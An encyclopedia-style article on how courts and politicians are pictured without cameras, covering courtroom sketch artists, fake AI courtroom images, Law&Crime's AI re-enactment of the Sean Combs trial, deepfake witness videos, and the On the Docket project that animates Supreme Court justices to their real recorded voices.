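# AI-Generated Depictions of Real People in Court and Political Reporting

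## How courts and politicians are pictured when there is no photograph

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, audio or text from a prompt or source material. Since 2022, news organisations have used it to picture real people, including defendants, witnesses, judges, politicians and the dead. Some of these pictures are synthetic images, which the software makes wholly or mainly by itself and which may look like photographs or drawings. Others are AI-altered photographs, which are real photographs in which AI has changed or invented detail. Both carry a person's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. Members of the public also make and post such pictures, often about the same events.

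Many of these events took place where news photographers could not work, most clearly in court hearings, since many courts ban cameras. Newspapers and broadcasters have long relied instead on courtroom sketches, drawn by artists who attend the hearings. Politicians are sometimes sketched too. When Donald Trump pleaded not guilty to 34 felony counts in Manhattan in April 2023, only three approved artists could record his expressions, as the scholar Anita Lam recounts in York University's *Donald Trump and the dying art of the courtroom sketch*. The New Yorker put one of the three drawings on its cover, the first courtroom sketch to appear there.

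### Camera bans and their exceptions

The American ban on courtroom cameras goes back to the 1935 trial of Bruno Richard Hauptmann in New Jersey for kidnapping and murdering the baby son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Some 700 reporters and more than 130 cameramen came, and photographers reportedly climbed on the lawyers' table. The judge allowed filming only before and after the sessions. Newsreel crews filmed Hauptmann's questioning anyway, according to 99% Invisible's *Courtroom Sketch*, and the footage played to packed cinemas in New York. In 1937 the American Bar Association responded with Canon 35, an ethics rule against photography and broadcasting in court, and many state courts adopted it.

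Federal courts went further. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has banned photography in the courtroom during proceedings, and the broadcasting of those proceedings, since 1946. In 1972 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, extended the ban to civil cases. U.S. Courts' *History of Cameras, Broadcasting, and Remote Public Access in Courts* describes how the policy has since been loosened in places. A pilot programme put cameras in some civil hearings from 1991 to 1994, but the Conference declined to continue it after a majority concluded that the intimidating effect on some witnesses and jurors was cause for concern. Since 1996 each federal court of appeals has decided for itself whether to allow cameras, and since 2023 judges have been allowed to stream live audio of civil hearings outside trial when no witness is testifying. The Supreme Court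 does not allow cameras but has provided live audio of its arguments since May 2020.

Federal criminal trials remain closed to cameras. News organisations asked for a change before Trump's expected federal trials, but the responsible committee rejected it almost unanimously in November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Rejects Media Bid to Allow Cameras in Criminal Trials* (2024) reported that members who had studied the question feared the effect on witnesses and victims, and pointed to cases involving sexual abuse, gangs and confidential informants. A federal judge, Edmond Chang, has since proposed exceptions to Rule 53 in U.S. Courts' *Rules Suggestion 25-CR-I* (2025), but they cover only victims and the people who take custody of a defendant on bail, and would not let the press film.

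State courts vary in how far they allow cameras. In *Estes v. Texas* (1965) the Supreme Court held that television coverage had denied a defendant due process. In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981) it held that states may write rules that admit cameras. All 50 states have done so, according to a timeline by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2008), though some allow them only in appeals. High-profile trials have also affected judges' willingness to admit cameras. The televised murder trial of O.J. Simpson in 1995 was widely mocked and put many judges off. The trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, was streamed live from Minneapolis in 2021 with few problems, and the lead prosecutor, who had opposed the broadcast, changed his mind. Minnesota then dropped its requirement that both sides consent to cameras.

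In the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, artists are not even allowed to draw while the court is sitting, so they watch, then leave and draw from memory or notes. Priscilla Coleman, who has worked for the British broadcaster ITN for more than 20 years, writes down details such as head size, nose shape and tie colour without taking her eyes off the accused. England and Wales have relaxed their 1925 ban on recording for some appeals and, since 2022, for sentencing in the Crown Court.

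German court hearings are public by law, but only to the people in the room. In 1964 the Bundestag prohibited sound and film recordings of hearings for broadcast or publication, with no exceptions. In the exhibition catalogue *Fotografieren Verboten! Die Gerichtszeichnung*, edited by Sölter, Lisa Teske and Volker Messing describe what followed. Camera crews may usually film the judges and parties coming in but must leave before the hearing begins, which is why German newspapers carry so many pictures of defendants hiding their faces behind folders. Parliament opened parts of Constitutional Court hearings to cameras in 1998, and nearly twenty years later it let the other federal courts admit them for the announcement of some judgments. Murder trials still cannot be broadcast. Teske and Messing agree with this, because prejudgment by the media would itself be a punishment and because a witness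 who knows that millions are watching may not speak freely. German court drawing was at its height in the decades after 1964. Its best-known artist, Erich Dittmann, made around 600 drawings, including ones of the defendants in the Auschwitz trials.

### What a sketch artist does

The American courtroom artist's job took shape in 1964, when CBS sent the illustrator Howard Brodie to Jack Ruby's trial for killing Lee Harvey Oswald. Most courtroom artists have been freelancers ever since. "Seating is everything," the Los Angeles artist Bill Robles told a panel, according to CJR's *Courtroom sketches from infamous trials get a new exhibit* (2017). A drawing of the press at a 1984 trial shows Brodie with opera glasses attached to his spectacles. In Courthouse News' *Meet the artists documenting courtrooms in watercolors and pastels*, the French artist Sylvie Guillot complained that courts never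 reserve a seat for the sketch artist.

Time is the other constraint, and the artists Courthouse News interviewed all called speed the greatest stress of the work. Jane Rosenberg, who has drawn in New York courts since 1980, said in an interview published by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that she looks first for what distinguishes a person's head from a generic one, and then for the expression of the moment. Materials have to suit the conditions, so pastels, pencils and markers are common. Art Lien, a Baltimore artist, lost his first job because his watercolours ran.

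Courtroom artists have to sell their drawings while the story is still news. Christine Cornell, who started in 1975, remembers taping sketches to a wall or the side of a news truck while television stations queued to film them. Now she photographs them with her phone and sends the photos to clients. In 2017, New York media often paid $350 to $500 an assignment. Artists usually keep the copyright, which can be worth more than the fee. Center for Art Law's *Who will Sketch the Plaintiff?* reported that Pat Lopez sued the Associated Press and Getty Images for reselling her work, by her account at up to $12,000 for a one-month licence. Rosenberg estimated that New York had about 17 courtroom artists in the 1980s and perhaps five by 2017.

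These artists say they offer testimony. In France's *Courtroom sketches of the Sean 'Diddy' Combs trial*, Cedric Hohnstadt, who draws trials in Minnesota, describes the artist as a stand-in for everyone who cannot be in the room, and Lien says the work is more journalism than art. Sometimes a sketch is the only visual record, as with Guillot's drawing of the French serial killer Guy Georges confessing. Mona Shafer Edwards, a Californian artist, claims complete neutrality in Complex's *Meet the Artist Behind Illustrations From the Tory Lanez, Kardashian Trials*: "I don't have a side ever."

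That is hard to accept in full. A sketch may compress hours of a hearing into one scene, and Lam points out that artists also draw people closer together than they sat. The choice of moment matters as much. Of the three artists at Trump's arraignment, only Rosenberg drew him glum, with his arms crossed, eyeing the district attorney, Alvin Bragg. Bragg is outside the drawing, so Trump seems to scowl at the viewer. Rosenberg's version was the one that spread around the world. Elisabeth de Pourquery, who draws trials in France, told Courthouse News that she can sometimes tell from a defendant's body whether he is lying or guilty, a judgment no careful reporter would print as fact. An artist's opinion can affect how a mouth is drawn without anyone being able to identify it.

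Some defendants ask sketch artists for more flattering drawings. By Rosenberg's account, Harvey Weinstein asked her for more hair, and the music producer Sean Combs, on trial in 2025 in a federal court without cameras, asked her to soften him and complained that one sketch made him look like a "koala bear". Social media users found some of the Combs sketches cartoonish. Rosenberg had faced harsher criticism in 2015, when people compared her drawing of the quarterback Tom Brady to Quasimodo. Lien said of his colleagues that "some of the sketch artists are not really that good", and blamed poor working conditions for other weak sketches. The Combs trial also prompted the Law & Crime Network to make AI videos of the testimony.

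Courtroom sketch artists can be held accountable for their work. A sketch carries the artist's name, other people in the room can dispute it, and the judge can punish the artist. At the child pornography trial of the singer R. Kelly in Chicago, the judge told artists to draw jurors as blank ovals, then barred the Chicago Tribune's artist for the rest of the trial after she gave some jurors facial expressions, according to ABA Journal's *Judge Bars Sketch Artist From R. Kelly Trial*.

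### Three things generative AI can do with a likeness

Generative AI can make a new picture of a person, animate a still picture of them, or alter a photograph. These uses differ in how much of the result comes from a camera.

To make a new picture, the user types a description. The software has been trained on an enormous number of captioned images. In the most common design, it starts with random visual noise and removes it in small steps, each bringing the image closer to the description. A famous person's name is enough to produce their likeness because the training images include many photographs of them. For someone obscure, the user can supply a photograph. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used a new version of the image generator Midjourney, which could imitate the look of news agency photographs, to produce scores of pictures of police officers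 dragging Trump to the ground in a fictional arrest. Fortune (2023) reported that users shared and liked them tens of thousands of times. Trump was actually arraigned within weeks, and the public had the three drawings of that event.

Animation starts from an existing photograph or drawing. The software uses it as the first frame and generates plausible next frames, so that the eyes blink and the head turns. Other tools synthesise a voice and fit the lips to it. The face may be accurate, but the software has invented every movement, and if the words are invented too, the person appears to say something they never said. Bontke (2026) reported in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* that an Arizona judge relied on such a video of a dead victim when he sentenced the killer, and that an appeals court has thrown out the sentence.

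Software cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded, so when a user asks it to sharpen a blurred photograph, it adds detail typical of other faces. This can mislead people, although it can look like the most innocent use of AI. The German broadcaster DW examined a case in which somebody had run surveillance footage of a suspect through an image generator. Social media users compared the result with the mugshot of the man the FBI had caught and saw that the ears, mouth and shape of the face did not match. They announced that the FBI had the wrong man, but the differences came from the software. When DW's fact-checkers put the suspect's picture through ChatGPT, they also got an image that looked sharper and more detailed than the original.

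### Pictures with no witness behind them

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, testified at his fraud trial in Manhattan in October 2023. Cameras were banned, and Rosenberg was drawing him daily. While prosecutors were questioning him, a fake sketch of a square-jawed man with tousled hair and a blank stare spread on social media. Users thought a court artist had drawn it and joked that Bankman-Fried must have paid for the flattery. In *A fake courtroom sketch of a hulking Sam Bankman-Fried has gone viral*, Hurley reported that he could not find its origin but suspected AI. None of the artists in the courtroom had drawn it. "It's not his nose, it's not his face," Rosenberg told him, and her colleagues thought it looked like the actor Matthew Perry.

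Rosenberg can get a face wrong too. During the same trial, people compared her drawing of the witness Caroline Ellison to Munch's *The Scream*, and she replied that she had only ten minutes to draw it and that her later ones were better. She could explain the drawing because she had been in the courtroom. Nobody could do that for the fake, but its pastel-sketch style was enough to make people assume an artist had been there. That assumption has begun to hurt real courtroom artists. Rosenberg recalls that Donald Trump Jr., in court to testify in one of his father's cases, showed her an AI picture of Bankman-Fried on his phone and asked why she didn't make him look sexy as well.

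By 2026 AI-generated fakes looked like photographs. In June a jury in Collin County, Texas, convicted Karmelo Anthony of murdering Austin Metcalf, a 17-year-old whom he had stabbed at a school track meet the year before, and sentenced him to 35 years. Judge John Roach had barred cameras, livestreams and audio recording. Lopez drew the trial, and news outlets ran her sketches under her name. Layla Ferris, a verification producer, said in CBS News' *AI‑generated images fuel confusion during Karmelo Anthony trial* that her team had found numerous AI-generated images of the case on social media. Most had no label telling viewers that AI had made them, and nobody seemed to have noticed this in the comments she read.

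One widely shared picture showed Anthony crying in court. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, called it a fake without establishing how it was made. No cameras were in the room, so no authentic photograph could exist. The hair was also wrong. Anthony had medium-length dreadlocks when he was arrested in 2025, but a courtroom sketch of 4 June and his mugshot after sentencing both showed close-cropped hair. Although sketches are a looser form, this one was more accurate about his hair than the photorealistic picture. In 2024, PolitiFact had used the same kind of check on a picture of Trump in custody after his conviction in New York. He wore a striped tie in the picture but a plain blue one in court.

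People disagree about whether cameras would have prevented the Anthony fakes. Fox News (2026) reported that Roach told a local station that keeping cameras out was "an easy decision" that protected a fair trial. He stood by it despite complaints from reporters and the public. Cooke (2026), in *Judge Blocked Cameras in Karmelo Anthony Trial. Now We Know Why*, agreed with him and described the case as a test of whether a court can protect a trial from "online mobs". The opposing argument is that real footage would have given people something true to share and to check the fakes against. That argument has some force, but fabricated pictures also spread when the news has nothing to do with a courtroom. Fortune (2026) described them spreading rapidly online after the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that January. The verdict has stood so far, since a newly appointed judge refused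 Anthony a new trial in August, according to Barker, Rowe and Dial (2026), in *Karmelo Anthony’s bid for new trial denied by newly appointed judge*.

A camera ban makes a fake photograph easy to refute for anyone who knows about the ban. Ferris recommends asking first whether there were any cameras in the courtroom. That doesn't help with a fake sketch, because a real one could exist. To be sure about the Bankman-Fried picture, somebody had to ask the artists who were there.

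## An AI re-enactment of the Sean Combs trial

The maker of the Bankman-Fried sketch is unknown, but in May 2025 the Law&Crime Network produced AI pictures under its own name of the Sean Combs trial, another Manhattan trial closed to cameras. It took the words for the re-enactment from the official record. The network, founded by ABC News chief legal correspondent Dan Abrams, shows live trials and legal commentary, and its main YouTube channel had more than 6.5 million subscribers.

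The defendant was the music producer Sean Combs, also known as Diddy. Prosecutors charged him with racketeering conspiracy, sex trafficking and transporting people for prostitution, and told the jury that he had used his power to force two former girlfriends into sex acts. His lawyers conceded that he had a temper and could be physical, but argued that both women had consented, so much of the case depended on whether the jury believed the women. Casandra Ventura, a singer known as Cassie, testified under her own name, and the other woman testified under the pseudonym "Jane".

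Law&Crime announced on 12 May 2025, the day of the opening statements, that it would publish a series of AI re-creations, according to Advanced Television's *Law&Crime exclusive video recreation of Diddy trial powered by AI* (2025). These are synthetic videos that stage real events nobody filmed. Law&Crime promised "the exact words spoken" by witnesses, investigators and lawyers. Its president, Rachel Stockman, said that the public could not see or hear a federal trial firsthand, and that the network wanted to give "accurate, transparent access to what's actually being said in that courtroom".

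### From transcript to video

A court reporter records what each person says during a trial, who said it and in what order. The transcript usually leaves out how long a witness hesitated before an answer, whether her voice shook and where she was looking.

The network then had to choose which passages to animate, because the prosecution alone called 34 witnesses over 29 days. The first two videos showed Combs during the opening statements. Horvath wrote in *Diddy Trial Can Now Be Watched Through AI* that there were nine videos by mid-June, which included parts of the testimony of Ventura, the rapper Kid Cudi, a former Combs assistant who testified as "Mia", and Jane.

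The choice of which exchanges to re-enact can skew an account even when every word is accurate. Court TV's *Listen to Diddy's Word-for-Word Exchange With the Judge, Recreated By AI* (2025) heads a list of about 30 AI re-enactments from the trial, which the channel published between 27 May and 25 June. Some cover dry business, such as the meeting at which both sides agreed on the verdict form. Many more cover lurid or odd moments, such as the basketball players' names that Jane, Combs and a sex worker used for one another, or the plate of spaghetti that Combs allegedly threw at an assistant. In one clip, Mia describes what still triggers her fear of getting into trouble. In another, the defence lawyer Brian Steel asks her why she kept in touch with Combs after the alleged assaults. Someone who heard only the first clip would form a different impression of Mia from someone who heard only the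 second.

Sources conflict on who spoke the lines in Law&Crime's videos. The network posted a preview on 12 May with a disclaimer that included the sentence "All of the audio and visuals were recreated using AI". Mediaite, which Abrams also owns, printed the disclaimer in full in *Law&Crime Recreates Scenes From Diddy Trial With AI and Official Transcripts*. The same sentence accompanied a video of Jane's testimony released on 17 June, yet XXL's *AI Lets You Watch the Diddy Trial Now* credits the voice acting in that video to Sierra Gillespie and Bobby Szoke. Horvath also wrote that Gillespie and Szoke read out what had been said in court, but he was working from XXL's article, so his report isn't independent confirmation. XXL's reporter also mistook the Jane video, about the ninth in the series, for the first.

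Both accounts could be true. Software can convert a recording of one person reading into a different voice while keeping the reader's timing and emphasis. Or the network may have used the readings unaltered and reused a disclaimer it had written for earlier videos. Law&Crime did not name any software in its announcement or describe how it made the sound. The two people credited by full name most likely performed the Jane passage, with AI supplying at least the pictures, because the credit is otherwise hard to explain. If so, human performers decided how her answers sounded, although by then the network was attributing the "vocal intonations" to AI. That phrase does not appear in Mediaite's text of the first disclaimer.

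The faces are easier to explain, since Combs and Kid Cudi are so famous. Horvath thought the AI versions of the two men were "pretty spot on". XXL's reporter joked that the AI Combs also looked like a koala, a reference to the courtroom sketch that Combs had complained about. The software then had to animate the figures, and no footage existed for it to follow.

The Jane video is the best documented. It re-enacts part of her 5 June testimony. The network published it twelve days later, despite the "real-time understanding" promised in the announcement. An AI version of the prosecutor Maurene Comey questions Jane about her relationship with Combs, and an AI Combs also appears. The video never shows Jane's face.

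| Part of the Jane video | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Official transcript of 5 June |
| Who speaks, and in what order | Official transcript |
| Choice of passage | Law&Crime |
| Voices | Gillespie and Szoke, according to XXL; AI, according to the disclaimer |
| Tone and pace | Invented, by the readers or by the software |
| Comey's and Combs's faces | AI likenesses of real people |
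| Expressions and gestures | Invented by the software |
| Jane's hands and upper body | Invented by the software |

The sketch artists had protected Jane in the same way. Michigan Public (2025) ran a drawing by Jane Rosenberg in which the witness's face is obscured. Rosenberg could see how the witness sat and moved during her six days on the stand, but Law&Crime's software had only the witness's words to work from. That made the video safer for Jane than real footage with a blurred face would have been, because neither the body nor the voice was hers. It also meant that viewers watched an invented person deliver her testimony.

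Viewers could tell that some details were invented. In *Who Gets to Speak When AI Takes the Stand?*, Newberry quoted a YouTube commenter who noticed the witness's fingernails changing from bare to fully manicured and back. Video software often builds a long scene from short clips, and details change between clips when there is no real hand to copy. Viewers would have no such clue that a frown was invented.

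### True words and invented demeanour

Newberry, a student writer at the University of Northern Colorado, made the fullest argument against the videos. Stockman had spoken of bringing the proceedings "to life", and Newberry answered that simulating them is different. People read meaning into pauses, tone and posture even when they know this is unreliable, and a transcript doesn't preserve those details. She credited the network for stamping "AI GENERATED" on the video and hiding the witness's face, but objected that it had still imitated the witness's speech rhythm and movements.

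How a person speaks matters more in a trial than in most news, because American judges routinely tell jurors that they may consider a witness's manner when deciding whether to believe her. A woman asked whether she wanted to be in the room might say "yes" at once, or after ten seconds of looking at the floor. The two answers can look identical in a transcript, but a video has to show one or the other. The difference matters in this case because the defence was arguing that the women had consented.

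On 5 June, the day the Jane passage comes from, Judge Arun Subramanian warned the defence that he might remove Combs from the courtroom if Combs made facial expressions at the jury again. The video of that day's testimony shows Combs with expressions generated by software. Someone who had read about the warning could easily mistake these for the expressions that had angered the judge.

Law&Crime replied in its disclaimer, telling viewers that the movements and expressions "do not exactly mirror" what happened. This was honest in intent and more specific than a bare AI notice, but "exactly" suggests a near copy with small errors. Stockman said the videos were based entirely on official transcripts, so any resemblance to the real gestures would be luck. It would have been more accurate to say that the gestures were made up.

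A better defence is that news coverage has never shown demeanour neutrally. Sketch artists choose an expression, and reporters choose adjectives. Producers hired actors to read transcripts aloud long before generative AI, and Disney+'s *Diddy on Trial* (2025) did so for this same trial, with new re-enactments each week. An actor's tears are as invented as computer-generated ones, so the network could fairly ask why actors are acceptable and software is not.

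An AI re-enactment may differ from an acted one or a courtroom sketch in two ways. An actor's face isn't Combs's, which reminds viewers throughout that they are watching a performance. A convincing likeness removes that reminder, so viewers have only the notice to rely on. People can also account for the choices in a sketch or a performance. Rosenberg drew what she saw and can defend how she drew a mouth, and a director can explain why an actress paused. When software produces a glance, nobody may have decided on it or seen the real one. Audio alone is less of a problem in this respect because it has no invented face, although its tone and pace are still guesses.

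There is still a good argument that the videos widened access to the trial. Transcripts are long, and few people read them. The two videos of the opening statements each had hundreds of thousands of views within about a week, according to PetaPixel's *Diddy's Trial Recreated By AI Video Because of Courtroom Camera Ban*. One viewer wrote that they would love to watch the series because the real footage was unavailable, though others objected to the use of AI. A re-creation also presents questions and answers in sequence, while a news story might include only one quotation. XXL's article described the videos as an unprecedented but possibly "somewhat tainted" view of a federal case. However, these benefits come from the words, and a plain reading with the text on the screen would also have provided them. The faces made people want to watch. Law&Crime had a commercial interest in that, and in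 the same announcement it advertised its forthcoming podcast series about Combs.

### Jurors, witnesses and an unfinished trial

PetaPixel reported that Peter Odom, a criminal lawyer, had described a different problem to the British broadcaster ITV News. The videos showed the faces of jurors, whom courts normally keep out of the media. Odom assumed that AI had made up the faces, but asked what would happen if real people looked like them. The network replied that jurors and people in the gallery were "composite characters" who did not represent anyone's real appearance. PetaPixel added this to its article on 20 May, after publication.

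That answers the worry that the network had depicted the actual jurors, but not Odom's question, because a made-up face can resemble a stranger even with a notice underneath it. The risk of harm is remote, but it would have been easy to avoid. At R. Kelly's trial the judge had artists draw jurors as blank ovals, and Law&Crime kept Jane's face off the screen. It could have done the same for the jury, whose faces added nothing to the testimony.

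Newberry also objected on behalf of the witnesses, asking whether anyone had checked if Ventura wanted her voice cloned and her gestures mimicked. She assumed that nobody had. She feared that the public judges victims as too emotional or too calm, and that an AI version gives them one more appearance to answer for. Her point about gestures holds, but the claim about cloning lacks support, since the one detailed report on the voices has people acting them. Consent is also an awkward standard for court reporting. Witnesses in open court do not get to approve the sketches or the news stories, and the public nature of a trial depends on that. Ventura might reasonably make a narrower objection, that an account of her own abuse includes a realistic likeness of her doing things she did not do.

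All of this happened during the trial. The network told viewers in a disclaimer that the trial was continuing and that Combs was presumed innocent. The court had not sequestered the jury, so jurors went home at night, under orders not to watch anything about the case. A juror who broke that order would have seen a second version of testimony he had already watched, with the same words delivered in a different manner. There is no public evidence that any juror did. The section on defamation and court reporting discusses how far the law restrains publications that might influence a jury.

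### Witnesses who never testified

While Law&Crime animated real testimony, other people made videos about testimony that never happened. NewsNation's *Oprah, Alicia Keys and others targeted in Diddy trial deepfake videos* describes YouTube and TikTok videos that presented Oprah Winfrey, Jennifer Lawrence and Jim Carrey as witnesses, some with AI photographs of celebrities on the stand and false audio. In one, the court opened a "mysterious envelope" linked to Alicia Keys while she testified. In another, Eddie Murphy told jurors that Combs had abused him. None of these people appeared at the trial, and nobody had named them in the case.

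Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, identified 26 YouTube channels that had posted videos about Combs mixing false claims with low-quality AI material. Over twelve months their roughly 900 videos drew nearly 70 million views, an average of about 78,000 each. One channel, Pak Gov Update, had previously posted clumsy videos about pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which reached 18,000 views. After it switched to Combs, a video of almost half an hour, assembled from television clips and AI narration, drew 113,000. The video was billed as the rapper Jay-Z breaking his silence, and its thumbnail showed him in tears above the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said.

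People disagreed about the motive. Ally Madrone, of the media analysis company DeepMedia AI, told NewsNation that small accounts earn very little from such videos and that a deeper effort to spread misinformation was more likely. He said this was probably the first high-profile trial where he had seen deepfakes at this scale. Pak Gov Update, however, looks like a business following demand, since it switched from covering pensions to covering Combs and its audience grew sixfold. The Star's *AI videos push Combs trial misinformation, researchers say* (2025) adds that many creators sell courses on how to make money from viral AI material.

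The platforms acted late and on narrow grounds. YouTube and TikTok took down the videos that NewsNation sent them, though TikTok had already removed one. YouTube also closed several of the channels on Indicator's list, which The Star reported when the jury was already deliberating. YouTube cited its rules against spam. On that basis the offence was mass production, so a single careful forgery of a witness might have stayed up.

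Sara Jodka, a lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, thought jurors would not be fooled about who had testified, because they had been there. She worried more about fabricated material on events before the trial, such as a fake interview with a celebrity about Combs's conduct, which jurors could not check against memory. By that reasoning, Law&Crime's videos seem less likely than such fakes to mislead the jury, since they showed only what the jurors had heard. The public had no memory of the courtroom to check either kind of material against.

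AI labels did little to help viewers distinguish invented testimony from re-creations of real testimony. Soap Central's *Wendy Williams did not testify at Diddy's trial* examines a video of invented testimony by the talk-show host Wendy Williams. The uploader had conceded in writing that no verified court documents confirmed the claims, and the page carried a notice that sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated". A detection tool rated the voice-over 99% likely to be AI. Law&Crime's videos also carried a notice that AI had made the sound and pictures, so viewers could not tell from the notices alone whether the words were real. Law&Crime did tell viewers that the words came from court transcripts, but a forger could make the same claim. The only real check is to compare the words with the transcript, which anyone could do if a re-creation gave the date and page numbers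 of its passage.

### The verdict and after

On 2 July 2025 the jury acquitted Combs of racketeering conspiracy and sex trafficking and convicted him on two counts of transportation to engage in prostitution. In October Subramanian sentenced him to four years and two months in prison and fined him $500,000. Many of the fakes had portrayed Combs as worse than the indictment did, so the acquittals are weak evidence that jurors kept to what they had heard in court.

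XXL's reporter expected AI re-creations to become the norm for federal trials, but there is little public sign of that in 2026. Court TV's list of Combs re-enactments ended on 25 June 2025, before the closing arguments, and had no newer entry a year later. The likely reasons are that few federal trials have a defendant this famous and that the network took twelve days to release the Jane passage.

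Fabricated court scenes, which need no transcript, have grown much faster. In a later investigation, Indicator found 24 YouTube channels devoted wholly or mainly to AI-made legal, courtroom or police bodycam videos, with more than 1.7 billion views in total. Two channels in this niche had used a synthetic Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, to read scripts warning of legal trouble for Trump and his allies. Some channels alternated real courtroom footage with invented scenes. YouTube had marked some of the videos as altered or synthetic, but several channels displayed no such notice, applied it inconsistently, or labelled AI material only as "auto-dubbed".

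Reporters who cover real trials now compete with such videos. In Courthouse News Service's *Generative justice*, Nate Eaton, who runs a court programme on the YouTube channel East Idaho News, said these rivals use catchy headlines, realistic pictures and an AI voice, and that some get millions of views. He said he could also cover a million cases if he only wanted to churn out videos. Edward Delp, a Purdue University professor who has studied manipulated media for 25 years, thinks people will believe such scenes even when they are labelled.

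In June 2026, two bipartisan bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced, and the Judicial Conference, which still opposes them, raised the problem of deepfakes, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. Trial footage would give forgers real voices and movements to copy. But footage of the Combs trial would also have shown Jane's questioning, apart from her face, so Law&Crime would have had no reason to invent the scene.

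## AI video of Supreme Court justices set to their real voices

Law&Crime worked from a transcript, so it had to guess how each witness sounded. The public can eventually get audio recordings of US Supreme Court opinion announcements, though the Court allows no cameras. When the Court decides a case, the justice who wrote the majority opinion usually summarises it aloud in the courtroom, and a justice who strongly disagrees may read out a dissent. In February 2026 a project called On the Docket launched with videos in which AI likenesses of the justices deliver these announcements in the justices' own recorded voices.

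Jerry Goldman, a professor emeritus at Northwestern University, leads the project. He also created Oyez, a website that has offered the Court's recordings to the public since 1996 and now gets more than 12 million visits a year. His academic partner is Timothy Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota who has studied the Court for more than 30 years. Spooler, an AI media company, produced the videos, and the design agency Idib built the website. Goldman is president of the nonprofit foundation in Illinois that pays for the work, according to On the Docket's *About*.

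### Months of waiting for the audio

The Court began taping its public sessions in 1955, but few people knew this until 1993, when the law professor Peter Irons broke an agreement with the National Archives and published some of the recordings on cassette. The Court threatened legal action but backed down. It now streams its oral arguments, where lawyers answer the justices' questions, but not its opinion announcements. It gives recordings of the announcements to the National Archives after the term ends, and Oyez may then need months to process them. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court still reluctant to allow livestreaming of opinion announcements* reported in June 2024 that most of the announcements from the 2022–23 term had not reached Oyez until early that year.

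Until then, only the people who were in the courtroom, about 200 by Goldman's estimate, have heard an announcement. Hoover notes in *Can AI Give You a Seat Inside the Supreme Court?* that the Court generally declines to explain the delay. When Goldman once asked Chief Justice John Roberts about it in person, Roberts replied that this had long been the policy and that the other justices do not approve an announcement before a colleague delivers it. Goldman told Collins in *An interview with Jerry Goldman, founder of the Oyez Project* that same-day release might also encourage grandstanding, though he admitted that he was guessing at Roberts's thoughts.

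Johnson thinks the justices also fear that the media will cut their words into sound bites, as happens to members of Congress. The law professor Steve Vladeck has answered that live audio of the arguments has not had this effect. He also thinks the public misses out by not hearing the announcements, because justices sometimes say things that are not in the written opinions. In 2007 Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a case about race and school admissions, said from the bench that it was rare in the law for "so few" to have "quickly changed so much", a line that does not appear in his written dissent.

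On the Docket cannot shorten the wait for the recordings, since it needs them to make its videos. By the time it can make one, the decision is no longer news, and anyone willing to listen to the audio can find it on Oyez. The videos are for people who would not do that. Johnson says younger people are much more likely to watch a video than to read or listen.

### From the archive to the screen

The project's website, On the Docket, describes a four-step method. The team gets the original recording from the National Archives and leaves it unaltered. It uses photographs of the justices to generate still images of them in the courtroom. Software then animates each still to match the recording, so the lips appear to form the words. Finally, the team labels the pictures as AI-generated. Spooler's *On the Docket* (2026) gives the same account.

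The team also studied the justices' gestures and facial expressions in videos of their speeches. An animated Roberts may therefore tilt his head much as the real one does, but there is no evidence that the real Roberts tilted it at that point in the announcement. Early attempts had more obvious errors. Johnson told NPR that some commands produced "something completely uncanny", such as justices vanishing from the bench or all bending forward at once.

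One of the first videos shows the announcement of *Trump v. United States* on 1 July 2024. The Court ruled 6–3 that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and presumptive immunity for other official acts. Roberts summarises the decision for 14 minutes, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor then delivers her dissent. The summary and dissent together last 38 minutes.

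*A dramatic last day in the courtroom*, Walsh's account of that morning, describes Sotomayor opening with a line that was not in her written dissent, "Saying it is so doesn't make it so", and closing without the customary word "respectfully". The recording preserves both. Walsh also noticed that Justice Neil Gorsuch was absent, and that Michael Dreeben, a lawyer on the prosecution's side, took notes intently while Roberts spoke. Neither fact is audible in Roberts's voice. A team working from the sound alone could easily put Gorsuch in his usual chair, so the makers of such a video need a witness's account to get even the number of people on the bench right.

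The courtroom artist William Hennessy also made an eyewitness sketch that day, showing a single scene of Roberts speaking from the bench. The video, by contrast, shows 38 minutes of movement that its makers never saw.

Setting AI video to the justices' real voices is more accurate than Law&Crime's re-creations from transcripts, though the faces and gestures are still invented. Viewers hear the justices' own pauses, emphasis and tone, so they can tell how forcefully Sotomayor objected.

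According to Brown (2026), in *With AI, Supreme Court is seen as well as heard*, Johnson's team tried to limit the harm from invented faces by not making any justice look irritated or in agreement, because the team had not been in the courtroom. This rule is sensible, especially for justices who are listening. But a composed face also gives an impression of how a justice looked, as when Sotomayor said that she dissented "with fear for our democracy".

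### How NPR presented the project

Most people first heard of On the Docket from Nina Totenberg, NPR's legal affairs correspondent. In her radio report, *An AI project is creating videos to go with Supreme Court justices' real words*, Totenberg (2026) described the figures as avatars and explained that only the sound was real. She played extracts from Roberts's summary and Sotomayor's dissent. Her listeners heard the authentic audio but had to go to NPR's website to see the AI-generated pictures.

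The written version, Michigan Public's *AI brings Supreme Court decisions to life* (2026), calls the result "both riveting and a bit eerie" and predicts that the Court will probably dislike it. Both versions also say the team is using AI to recreate what people in the courtroom saw. That is too generous, because the team has a record only of what those people heard. Totenberg's own distinction between real audio and artificial video is more accurate.

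### Slightly unreal on purpose

The team chose to make the justices look slightly like cartoons, although Johnson told Brown that the team has very realistic versions and that they are fairly easy to make. He wanted the public, lawyers and the justices themselves to understand that the authentic audio was what mattered, and he thought visibly animated figures would make the line between real sound and artificial picture "incredibly stark".

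A cartoon-like style is a harder safeguard to remove than a written label. People who repost a clip can crop out a caption or leave it behind, but they cannot easily change the style of the whole picture, which matters for a project that relies on social media. The faces themselves are also a constant reminder that no camera took the picture, which the Combs videos lacked. The section on audiences covers the evidence on whether a cartoon-like style prevents confusion.

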